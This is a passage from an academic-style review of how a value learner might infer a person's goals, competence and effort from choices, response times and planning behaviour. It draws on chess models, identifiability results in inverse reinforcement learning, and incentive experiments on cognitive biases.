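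These tests separate habits from rewards only because the researchers supplied the true reward. They also fixed the penalty for attention at one unit per object, so they didn't estimate how reluctant each driver was to attend. When the reward is unknown, a driver who crosses a patch of ice may not have noticed it or may not mind it. Rewards failed to fit an inattentive driver's behaviour in the earlier test, which suggests that these two explanations can sometimes predict different driving. Banerjee and colleagues didn't infer habits and rewards together or test the method on people, and they leave both to future work.

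### Chess models with separate inputs for rating and time

Chess websites record approximate measures of competence and effort. A player's rating summarises her skill, and the clock limits how long she can think. Both measures are imperfect, since ratings come from timed games and so partly reflect speed, and a player with ten minutes left may still move at once. But a model that takes both the rating and the clock as inputs can vary one while holding the other constant.

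*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to predict human moves using both players' ratings. Changing the player's own rating altered up to 22% of the network's predictions, while changing the opponent's altered at most 6%. The training data deliberately included more games between unequal players, which makes the effects of the two ratings easier to tell apart. The result supports the suspicion that the opponent's rating mattered in the budget model mainly as a substitute for the player's own. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that predicts 57.1% of moves in a standard test, but it has no clock input, and its training data excluded all positions after a player first had less than 30 seconds left.

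Otter takes the ratings, the time limit and the remaining time as inputs. With only the position and the ratings, it predicted 47.6% of moves. Adding the previous 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the time inputs raised it by a further 2.4. The gain from the time inputs was between 2.1 and 2.5 points in every rating band. Tarun Kumar S used only games with an estimated length of 8 to 25 minutes, and didn't test the time limit and the remaining time separately.

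In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) included much faster games. They trained two nearly identical networks, both with rating inputs, but set one network's time inputs to zero. The time inputs, which included the pace of recent moves, improved accuracy by 0.73 points overall and by 2.45 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. The overall gain grew with rating, from 0.61 points for players rated 1200–1500 to 0.91 for those rated 2100–2500. They suggest that stronger players respond to the clock more systematically, which makes their behaviour easier to learn.

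Players in time trouble may also face harder positions, so Dziwniel and Lu changed the clock and recent pace of play given to the model while keeping the board and ratings fixed. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model blundered on 11.4% with the real clock and pace, and on 9.0% with values from a comfortable game. By this estimate, time trouble accounts for about a fifth of the blunders in these positions. The rest include errors of competence, but also errors that players make when they have plenty of time and don't use it. The estimate depends on the model being accurate for combinations of board and clock that may be rare in real games.

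*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) lets users describe the players and the game in ordinary language. One version accepts the rating, the time limit, the remaining time and the time spent on the previous move. Siu and Istead also trained that version to predict the game's outcome and other details, so its results don't show how much the clock information contributes on its own.

None of these models uses the clock to set a search budget. Allie, a chess program that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, comes closer to modelling competence and effort separately. Its inputs include the players' ratings and the time limit, but not the remaining time. The ratings affect how its network chooses moves and evaluates positions. The network also predicts how long a person would think, and Allie searches in proportion to that prediction. The correlation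 between predicted and actual human thinking times was 0.70.

The researchers tested Allie in 7,483 online games against people, using several versions meant to match their opponents' level. Without search, its strength differed from theirs by an average of 127 rating points. Using the same amount of search in every position reduced the difference to 80 points. Searching in proportion to predicted thinking time, with the same average computation, reduced it to 49. This suggests that where a player directs her effort matters, as well as how much effort she uses.

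Search improved Allie's predictions of individual moves much less. Accuracy was 55.7% without search and 55.9% with either kind of search, although search scaled to thinking time helped more for players rated 2300 and above. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the original Maia models, found that tree search made predictions of human moves worse. A budget can therefore make a model play about as well as a person without making it much better at predicting which moves she will choose. A value learner has to infer her goals from those moves.

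## When can behaviour reveal goals, competence and effort separately?

The search budgets that Jacob, Gupta and Andreas fitted to chess moves could reflect skill, difficulty or effort, and more games of the same kind wouldn't have shown which. This is an identifiability problem. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine its value. The researchers could at least assume that players wanted to win. A value learner has to infer what people want as well as how hard they think and how good they are at it.

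### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from the way she pursues them. They represent the way she pursues her goals as a planner, p, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of her skill, laziness and bias. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) is the policy she follows. They assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her further would reveal nothing new.

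Suppose she is the saver who picks fund B. Three strange explanations fit everything she does:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever reward function it receives.
- She is perfectly rational, and her reward function gives 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
- She gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the worst option.

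Every sensible explanation of her behaviour also has a reversed version, in which her likes and dislikes are swapped and her planner swaps them back before using them. Both versions produce the same behaviour, so the observer can't rule out that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want.

Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the observer knows the planner, a problem that Rawat and Rust trace through econometrics and machine learning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences unchanged, and that observing the person in more environments can remove much of the rest. Observing more environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown. For any policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, there is then some reward function under which that policy falls short of the best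 result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

### The simplest explanation may be a strange one

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running p on R gives the person's policy, so no pair that fits her can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three strange explanations consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest that fit. Reversing a sensible explanation adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed version is almost as simple as the original.

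A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program than the strange ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that includes this bias has to specify its strength for each product. The strange explanations don't need this detail, because under them everything a person does is wanted, unwanted or meaningless.

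Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this last step. But what they prove is enough to show that simply preferring short programs can't single out the sensible explanation, which would at best tie with its reverse. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Their result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is one character long.

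People face the same problem when they judge each other, yet they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation. They call them normative assumptions.

### What else can an observer use?

One option is to look at how a person reaches her decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. If she wants money, she calls because the cards make it unlikely that Bob has the tens. If she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she calls because his confidence convinces her that he has them. Her call fits either goal, but if Alice were a program, its code would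 show whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when those chances were good or bad. The observer would still need to know what the variables in the code stand for. Response times and records of what a person looks at reveal much less about this process.

An observer can also learn the planner from people whose goals it knows, then apply it to others. Assuming that everyone shares one planner isn't enough, because reversing both the planner and everyone's goals leaves behaviour unchanged. Knowing one person's goal rules out that reversal, but not more unusual planners that treat each goal differently. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising attempt, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Separating competence from effort could help, because the two may not carry over equally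 well from one setting to another. A saver's skill at comparing fees should be similar whether she is playing for points or choosing her own pension, but she may try much harder in one case than the other.

Resource-rational analysis may provide a third source of information, since it predicts which planners people should have. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the idea that apparent biases were the best use of limited thinking in the environments where humans evolved. They judge this idea extremely difficult to apply and object that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

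Even if an agent were perfectly competent, its beliefs would still be unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems that choose the best action given their beliefs, and whose beliefs about the effects of their actions are correct in the setting where they were observed. In one example, a system that prescribes treatments is given new patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs fit all the system's earlier behaviour but would lead it to prescribe opposite treatments for the new patients.

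### Which errors in the human model do harm?

Every model of human behaviour is partly wrong, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses this for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann noise still finds the best behaviour for a person if, in every situation, she takes the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern her mistakes follow.

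Saver A meets this condition because she picks the right fund 80% of the time when 10 units are at stake. The chess beginner doesn't, because she almost never finds the six-move manoeuvre, and a Boltzmann learner will infer that she didn't want to win the knight that way. Low competence can therefore cause the learner to infer the wrong thing about what is best for someone, even with unlimited data. Low effort can do the same if it makes the person usually choose the wrong action.

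A machine often can't carry out the best behaviour, so it needs a ranking of the alternatives that matches the person's own. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann learner can infer this ranking with the wrong beta, but only if all its other assumptions are correct. A wrong beta only rescales the rewards, as long as the person's actual beta is the same in every situation. If someone concentrates on some decisions and rushes others, a learner that assumes a constant beta may still find the best option for that person but rank the others wrongly.

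Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that none of the standard models is robust to an error, however small, in the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward is worth. Suppose someone receives 950 on entering a room and pays 1,000 one step later when she leaves. If rewards lose 5% of their value per step, the payment is worth 950 on entry and the two sums cancel out. An observer who assumes this rate can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward function includes them. If she really discounts by 4%, the payment is worth 960 and she loses 10 by entering. Scaling up both sums can make this loss arbitrarily large. Being wrong about the effects of actions causes similar problems.

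The same paper shows that a small difference in behaviour can go with a large difference in goals. Someone who picks chocolate 51% of the time and someone who picks it 49% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Confusing the two seems harmless if both people are nearly indifferent, but low competence could also bring a strong preference down to 51%, and a machine that guessed the preference wrong would then do real damage.

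These results concern guarantees, so they describe what can go wrong, not what usually does. Kim and colleagues inferred similar rewards from pedestrians and drivers whether or not they assumed unlimited foresight, although the true rewards were unknown. Skalse and Abate also accept that some of the worst cases may disappear if the learner can rule out odd reward functions in advance. They are less persuaded by the reassuring bound from Hong and colleagues, because it uses a distance between reward functions that can be tiny even when the two functions rank every policy in opposite orders, and because it relies on a condition that Hong and colleagues don't show to hold in typical cases.

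### What the toy model can and can't separate

Adding a second dimension of error gives the observer another unknown to estimate. That helps only if the data vary in a way that affects the two dimensions differently. In the toy model of the two savers, the error rate is

error = (1 − c) + κ/(Sk)

where c is the highest accuracy a saver can approach, k her speed of thought, κ her cost of thinking and S the stakes. At one level of stakes, a low c and a high κ/k can produce the same error rate, so the extra parameter achieves nothing.

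Varying the stakes separates competence from effort, provided the observer knows S and which fund suits the saver. Plotted against 1/S, the error rate is a straight line with slope κ/k and intercept 1 − c, the error rate that would remain if the stakes were unlimited. Saver A errs 20% of the time at S = 10 and 11% at S = 100, which gives a slope of 1 and a c of 0.90. Saver B errs 20% and 2.9% of the time at the same stakes, which gives a slope of 1.9 and a c of 0.99.

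This takes a lot of data. Even with 100 choices at each level of stakes, chance alone would leave the estimate of saver A's c uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. That is barely precise enough to distinguish her from saver B. Savers don't choose a pension fund 200 times, so the observer would have to use her other financial decisions and assume that her competence is the same in all of them.

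To separate κ from k, the observer has to measure how long she takes. If she thinks at all at the lower stakes, raising them tenfold makes her think for ln(10)/k units longer. That is 2.3 units with k = 1 and 4.3 units with k = 0.53. Neither κ nor any fixed delay, such as the time it takes to read the page, affects this increase. The observer can therefore calculate k from the increase, and then κ from the ratio.

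All this assumes that the observer knows how much the stakes matter to her. Usually it knows only the amount of money, m. If she values each dollar at w, then S = wm and the formula becomes

error = (1 − c) + κ/(wmk)

Now w and κ appear only as a ratio, and the same ratio determines how long she thinks. Saver B is 1.9 times as averse to thinking as saver A. Someone equally able who is as averse to thinking as saver A, but cares only 53% as much about money, will make the same choices as saver B in the same time, so we cannot tell the two apart however much data we collect on these choices and times.

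This confusion doesn't always matter. If a machine can compare the funds without effort, both people would want it to pick the better one. But if it must weigh money against an adviser who matters equally to both, the person who cares less about money would give up nearly twice as much of it for the adviser. The machine could discover this difference by offering them simple choices between money and an adviser, which take hardly any thought.

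The inference is harder when the observer doesn't know which fund suits her. If she picks fund A 80% of the time at low stakes and 89% at high stakes, the toy model implies that she wants what A offers, because it assumes that thinking brings people closer to their goals. Without this assumption, she might want fund B and be misled more often the more she thinks. That can happen, as when a page about past returns pushed Choi and colleagues' students towards costlier funds. The assumption that thinking helps is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is reasonable for most decisions, but the observer can't check it from choices alone.

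### How response times help

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use response times to solve a related problem. Someone who picks option x more often than y may not value it more. Suppose her feelings vary, so that x seems better by 1 unit on 60% of occasions and y seems better by 2 units on the other 40%. She usually picks x, but on average she values y more by 0.2 units. The usual statistical models rule this out by assuming that this variation is symmetric, which choices alone can't confirm.

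Response times can reveal the lopsidedness because people tend to decide faster when one option seems much better. In this example, she would pick y quickly, on the occasions when it seems far better, and x slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she values x at least as much as y if, at every moment on the clock, she is at least as likely to have already chosen x as to have already chosen y. Formally,

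p × F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_y(t) for every time t

where p is how often she picks x, and F_x(t) and F_y(t) are the shares of her x and y choices that she makes within time t. The example fails this test, because the quick choices are all of y, so the observer draws no conclusion. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, only that larger differences in value produce faster choices. It always gives the right answer on data from standard models with symmetric noise.

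If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the observer never saw offered together. Someone who picks z over x slowly and z over y quickly probably prefers x to y, because x must have been closer to z in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the observer has to compare a particular percentile of each response-time distribution, not the averages. The right percentile for each pair depends on how often the person picked z.

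None of this measures competence or effort. A common model of response times, the drift-diffusion model, comes closer. In it, a person gathers noisy evidence until the balance in favour of one option reaches a boundary, B. The average speed at which the evidence builds up is called the drift, and *ResponseRank* and other work often set it to a constant s times the difference in value. Someone who demands more evidence has a higher boundary, which is a form of effort, and someone who gathers it more efficiently has a higher s, which is a form of competence. With the amount of random noise fixed at 1, the model predicts

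accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × B × s × gap))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with beta equal to 2Bs. Beta can therefore combine effort and competence, and decision times can separate them. A person with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1 picks the better option 88% of the time. A person with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2 picks it equally often but takes four times as long.

Even with response times, we can estimate only the product of s and the gap, so a fast drift may mean that she is good at comparing the options or that she has a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength when it learns rewards from people's comparisons. This works best when the raters whose times are compared are equally quick at the task. The drift-diffusion model also has no ceiling on accuracy, since a high enough boundary removes every error, so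 it can't represent saver A.

### How response times mislead

A long response time can mean that the stakes are high or that they are very low. The savers in the toy model think longer when the stakes rise, but in the experiments that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues draw on, people spend longest choosing between options of nearly equal value, where they have least to lose. Both can be true, because a person may know that a decision is important without yet knowing that the options are close. An observer can't tell which applies from response time alone, but an experimenter can by announcing the stakes and varying them separately from the difference in value between the options.

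Some psychologists have inferred from faster response times that certain choices are intuitive. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) re-examined two data sets. Once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option, they found no evidence that either type of choice was systematically faster. They could also make a difference in speed appear or disappear by changing the options. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* adds that what is intuitive may differ from person to person, and that even the faster of two groups may have taken long enough to deliberate.

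Slow thinkers aren't necessarily less able either. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* reports that people with higher intelligence scores were faster only on simple tests, and took longer to reach correct solutions on hard problems without a time limit. But taking longer doesn't reliably bring success. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. If people fell for these answers mainly because they wouldn't make the effort, those who took longer should have done much better, but time and accuracy were only weakly correlated. The correlation could also be weak if some people took longer because they were careful and others because they were stuck.

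Even one person's slow choices may be less accurate than her quick ones. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) describes a result for drift-diffusion models in which accuracy rises with response time if the boundary (the amount of evidence required to choose) rises during deliberation, and falls if the boundary falls. Someone who requires less evidence the longer she deliberates is therefore least accurate on the choices that take her longest.

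### Watching people plan

Process tracing, which records the information a person looks at before she decides, shows more than response times do. In the Mouselab-MDP task, a participant sees a branching tree of hidden rewards and pays a small fee for each one she uncovers. She then chooses a path and collects the rewards along it. Her clicks show how much she planned, how far ahead she looked and when she stopped.

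Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020), in *Measuring the Costs of Planning*, used Bayesian IRL to infer how costly planning is for each person. They could infer this cost, rather than the rewards, because they already knew the rewards in the game. They found that people with a higher cost of considering future outcomes may be more biased towards immediate rewards and more likely to act without planning.

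In *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, Felso (2024) tested the method in an experiment that changed how costly planning was. The method reliably recovered individual differences in the cost of looking further ahead for around 70% of people. This is good evidence that process data can measure something related to effort, because the experimenter knew which costs had changed.

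It is less clear how far the measure applies outside the game. Felso found that the inferred costs did not predict people's questionnaire answers about their planning, life satisfaction, regrets and psychiatric symptoms, although exploratory analyses found several smaller correlations. The questionnaires may be inaccurate, which was one reason for developing the method. The costs may also change with the setting, and Felso leaves open whether they are stable traits. A value learner that measured someone's reluctance to plan in a game might therefore misinterpret her choice of pension if it used the same figure there.

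What an observer can learn about people also depends on the task they do. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated agents in the Mouselab task. Each agent looked one, two or three steps ahead and could remember the last two or the last five rewards it had uncovered. Memory capacity is a form of competence, while planning depth may reflect either effort or competence. An observer who knew the rewards tried to infer each agent's planning depth and memory capacity from its behaviour. There were six possible combinations, so guessing would identify the correct one 16.7% of the time.

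| Depth of the tree | Correct combination, exact test | Correct combination, repeated simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 88.3% |

In the shallowest trees, all six kinds of agent behaved almost identically, so more data from those trees would hardly have helped to tell them apart. Deeper trees gave the agents more chances to behave differently. The exact test's figures are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that it used only one data set for each combination, so the repeated simulations are the better guide. Accuracy didn't always improve with depth, though. In a separate analysis that inferred only planning depth, accuracy in the exact test fell from 100% in trees of depth 5 to 66.7% in trees of depth 6.

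These results are close to a best case, because the agents planned the way the observer's model assumed and the observer already knew their goals. Real people may plan in ways the model doesn't include, and an observer who also had to infer their goals would have more possible explanations for their behaviour.

### What each kind of data can separate

The table assumes that more thought doesn't lead people further from their goals. Without an assumption like this, none of these data can rule out a reversed goal.

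| Data | What an observer can separate | What it still can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Choices at one level of stakes | Nothing beyond an overall error rate | Competence, effort and strength of preference |
| Choices at several known stakes, with a known goal | The limit on accuracy (c) from errors that more thought would remove (κ/k) | Slow thinking from reluctance to think |
| The same choices with thinking times | Slow thinking (k) from reluctance (κ) | Reluctance from not caring, if the observer knows only the amount of money |
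| Repeated choices between two options, with response times | A real preference from lopsided noise | Strength of preference from skill at comparing options |
| Records of what people look at, with known rewards | Different costs of planning, for around 70% of people in Felso's experiment | A stable trait from a reaction to the task |
| Behaviour in deep planning tasks, with known rewards | Planning depth from memory capacity, in Dubey and colleagues' simulations | Goals from limits, since the rewards were given |
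| Easy choices between different goods | How much a person cares about one good compared with another | Competence from effort |
| Choices with known goals, followed by similar choices with unknown goals | Goals from errors, if people make the same errors in both | A new goal from a change in effort |

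## Do people's errors disappear when they try harder?

Varying the stakes can separate errors of competence from errors of effort if the observer knows the right answer and can measure how hard people try. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, met both conditions in an experiment that offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for a correct answer. These students thought for about 40% longer than students offered a hundredth as much, but made about as many mistakes on most problems.

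### A month's income for a right answer

The 1,236 students answered questions that test for four well-known errors:

- **Base-rate neglect.** In one question, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is.
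- **Failure of contingent thinking.** A friend claims that all his cards with an even number on one side are green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. To test the claim, one must turn over the 8 and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one instead of the brown.
- **Intuitive reasoning.** These questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting price for the ball is 10 shillings, but the right one is 5.
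- **Anchoring.** Each student received a number near 20 or 80 that depended on the last digit of their phone number. They said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, then estimated the time. Students with the higher number tended to give higher estimates.

The first two problems also had easier versions, which made six tasks in all. The easier medical question gave counts of women instead of percentages. The easier card problem had the same logical structure as the original but asked which customers in a bar to check for under-age drinking.

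Each student first answered two questions on one kind of error for a flat fee. They then answered two on another kind, and received a bonus if they got a randomly chosen one of the two right. Each session was randomly assigned a bonus of either 130 shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130). The large bonus was more than the median student earned in a month (12,000 shillings). The table compares results under the two bonuses, and its last column gives the largest improvement compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level.

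| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Base rates, percentages | 47% | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Base rates, counts | 52% | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Cards, bar | 28% | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

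Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. In the anchoring task, students took 24% longer with the large bonus, but the irrelevant number influenced their estimates as much as before. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%.

Enke and colleagues showed 68 experts (45 researchers and 23 Harvard students with training in experimental economics) how the students in the experiment had done without a bonus, and asked them to predict performance with a small and a large bonus. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%. They were right that errors wouldn't disappear, but more than half of their predictions fell outside the margin of error around the true result, and 90% of those were too optimistic.

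### Why a hundredfold bonus did so little

Enke and colleagues conclude that students often lacked the right way of looking at a problem, and spending longer on it didn't give them one. Among students with the same bonus, an extra minute on a problem was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in correct answers. The Cognitive Reflection Test may be the exception because its tempting answers are easy to check. For example, if the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110, and together they cost 120 rather than the 110 given in the problem.

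The effect of wording on the card problem supports this conclusion. Across all bonus levels, the same students answered the abstract version correctly 14% of the time and the bar version 57% of the time. Familiar wording therefore raised accuracy by 43 percentage points, while raising the bonus a hundredfold had no clear effect on either version. The students could evidently follow the logic when the setting brought it to mind.

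These results count against models in which higher stakes are enough to remove errors, such as the Boltzmann model with a constant beta. Enke and colleagues also think the anchoring result contradicts a resource-rational model by Lieder and colleagues, in which people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate for as long as the improvement is worth the time. Under that model, people should move further from the anchor when accuracy pays more.

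A resource-rational model with a limit on competence fits better. In the toy model of the two savers, multiplying the stakes by 100 removes 99% of the error from low effort and none of the error from limited competence. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, the error rate fell from 62% to 52% with the large bonus. Under the toy model, about 10 of the 62 points would be due to low effort and the other 52 to limited competence. But this assumes that the students cared only about the money. If they already wanted to solve the puzzles for their own sake, the large bonus multiplied their true stakes by much less than 100, and low effort could account for more of the remaining errors.

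Response time is also an imperfect measure of effort. It shows how long a student spent on a question, but not how hard she concentrated or whether she tried a new approach. She may have spent an extra minute rereading the question or rechecking a wrong answer.

It also doesn't show why she stopped. The large bonus added only 72 seconds per question on average, which is little for a chance at a month's income. Enke and colleagues suggest that the students may have found thinking unpleasant, expected it not to help, or been too sure of their answers. The last explanation has some support, because students' average confidence on a scale from 0 to 7 was 6.2 on both the Cognitive Reflection Test and the card problems, although most of their answers were wrong. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to keep thinking, however large the bonus. Some errors at high stakes could therefore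 still come from too little effort, but the extra minute helped only a little, which suggests that this wasn't the main cause.

Paying people to judge their own performance well may make them more overconfident. Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk?*, asked people to predict which words from a list they would later remember, in two experiments with 128 and 129 participants. Some participants could earn up to 5 cents for each accurate prediction, and they became much more overconfident than the others. In the first experiment, but not the second, they were also slightly better at telling which words they would remember. If people decide when to stop thinking by judging whether they are right, overconfidence will make them stop too soon.

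### Which tasks respond to pay

Camerer and Hogarth's explanation fits the Nairobi results. They compare skill to capital and effort to labour, and argue that extra effort helps only if the person has the skill the task requires. Higher pay helped most often in tasks that depend mainly on attention and persistence, such as memorising, clerical work and keeping track of past results to predict the next one. It often made no difference when a task was so easy that people already did well, or so hard that few had the necessary skill.

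One of the studies they review shows how much this depends on the task. Libby and Lipe showed people 28 procedures that an accountant might check in an audit. Those paid for each procedure they remembered worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee, and recalled 12.0 procedures on average, compared with 9.8. But when the task was to recognise the procedures on a new list, paying per procedure raised the average only from 15.8 to 16.3. Persistence helps more with searching one's memory than with recognising something, which takes little effort.

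Pupils widen with mental effort, so measuring them can reveal an increase in concentration that timing people would miss. Kahneman and Peavler taught people pairs of numbers and nouns, then offered 1 cent for remembering some of the nouns and 5 cents for others. Pupils widened slightly more for the 5-cent nouns, and people remembered 55% of those, compared with 18% of the 1-cent nouns.

Pay can also help skilled people more than unskilled ones. In an experiment by Awasthi and Pratt, a payment of $2.42 for each correct judgement lowered the share of people who made errors only slightly, from 46% to 41%. But the share fell from 44% to 21% among people who scored high on a test of perceptual ability, and the others didn't improve. An average over people with different skills can therefore hide a large effect of effort on some of them.

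Extra effort sometimes makes decisions worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from students' grades whether the students had graduated with honours, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. People without a bonus mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents per correct prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgement, and got 63% right. If the bonus group thought harder, as Camerer and Hogarth suggest, then a person's competence curve can slope downwards.

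Camerer and Hogarth describe their review as informal because they mostly included studies they happened to know. Newer results are similar. Bröder and colleagues cite a study by Lawson and colleagues in which payment raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points across six classic biases. They also cite another study in which payment improved performance on simple accounting tasks but not on very difficult ones.

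### Not engaging and not knowing

The psychologist Keith Stanovich makes a distinction close to the one between effort and competence. Some people give a wrong answer because they settle for the first one that comes to mind. Others think about the problem but lack the rule or concept they need. Stanovich calls such knowledge "mindware", which includes the laws of probability and the habit of looking for evidence against a claim.

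In a 2008 paper, Stanovich and Richard West describe three things a person needs to replace a tempting wrong answer. She must have the relevant mindware, notice that her first answer may be wrong, and hold that answer back while she works out a better one. Missing mindware is a limit on competence. Failing to notice usually looks like low effort, but higher stakes may not correct it, because she doesn't know there is anything to think about. Holding back the first answer depends on both competence and effort, because people differ in how long they can do it and in how willing they are to try.

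If mindware matters in this way, the time people need should depend on what they know. Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, tested this with several problems. In one, students imagined six rolls of a die with four red faces and two green ones, winning a dollar for each colour they predicted correctly. The best plan is to predict red every time, which wins $4 on average. Many people instead predict four reds and two greens, which wins $3.33 on average. Among 172 students, 33% of those with better numerical skills chose red every time, compared with 7% of the rest. In a second study with 376 students, the figures were 73% and 23%.

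In both studies, the students who chose red every time also tended to answer faster. Corser and colleagues suggest that the problem is easy for anyone who understands that the rolls are independent. Some of the difference may arise simply because giving one answer six times takes less time than deciding where to put the greens. But that can't explain a similar result from a question that needed only one answer. Students had to say whether the better of two table-tennis players should prefer a game to 9 points or to 15. The right answer is 15, because luck matters less in a longer game, and students who chose it were again slightly faster.

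A third problem had the opposite pattern. Students could win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays, for example one with 1 red marble out of 10 and another with 9 out of 100. Those who took longer picked the better tray more often. They had to know that the proportion matters and also compare two similar proportions carefully. The relation between time and accuracy can therefore reverse depending on whether a problem needs knowledge alone or knowledge and sustained attention. However, these are correlations, because the students were not made to answer more slowly or quickly.

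Some recent experiments suggest that people can reach a correct answer without first resisting a tempting wrong one. Corser and colleagues describe work by Bago and De Neys, who asked people for their first intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem and then let them think. Most of those who ended with the right answer had given it on the first attempt. Raoelison and colleagues found that cognitive ability was more closely related to correct first answers than to later corrections. With enough practice, people may apply mindware without noticeable effort, so a quick answer can reflect high competence rather than a lack of care.

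### Caution and skill in quick decisions

The drift-diffusion model describes decisions that take a second or so. In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The drift rate (v) measures something close to competence. The distance between the boundaries (a) measures caution, which is close to effort. Researchers also estimate the non-decision time (t₀), which is the time taken by everything else, such as seeing the question and pressing the button. They estimate the starting point too, which is closer to one boundary if the person expects or prefers that answer.

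With the noise fixed at 1 and a start halfway between the boundaries, her accuracy follows the two-option Boltzmann formula with av in place of β × gap, and her

average response time = t₀ + (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as av grows. Suppose a = 2 and v = 1. She is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds, not counting t₀. If she becomes more cautious and a rises to 3, her accuracy goes up to 95% but she takes 1.36 seconds. If she instead becomes more skilled and v rises to 1.5, her accuracy also goes up to 95%, but she takes only 0.60 seconds. In practice, researchers fit the model to the full spread of response times for both right and wrong answers.

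Experiments give some support to this reading of the quantities. Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020) explain in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* that people set their boundaries further apart when experimenters ask for accuracy and closer together when they ask for speed. Drift rates are higher in easier tasks and among people with greater cognitive ability, so they reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the person's skill.

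Much of the slowing in people's responses before about age 60 seems to reflect caution and slower perception or movement, although psychologists often attributed it to slower information processing. In *Mental speed is high until age 60* (2022), von Krause, Radev and Voss fitted the model to data from more than a million people, aged 10 to 80, who had taken a test of racial associations that measures how fast they sort faces and words. Boundary separation and non-decision time rose with age, but drift rate began to fall steadily only from about 60. Using response time to measure skill would therefore underrate a careful 50-year-old.

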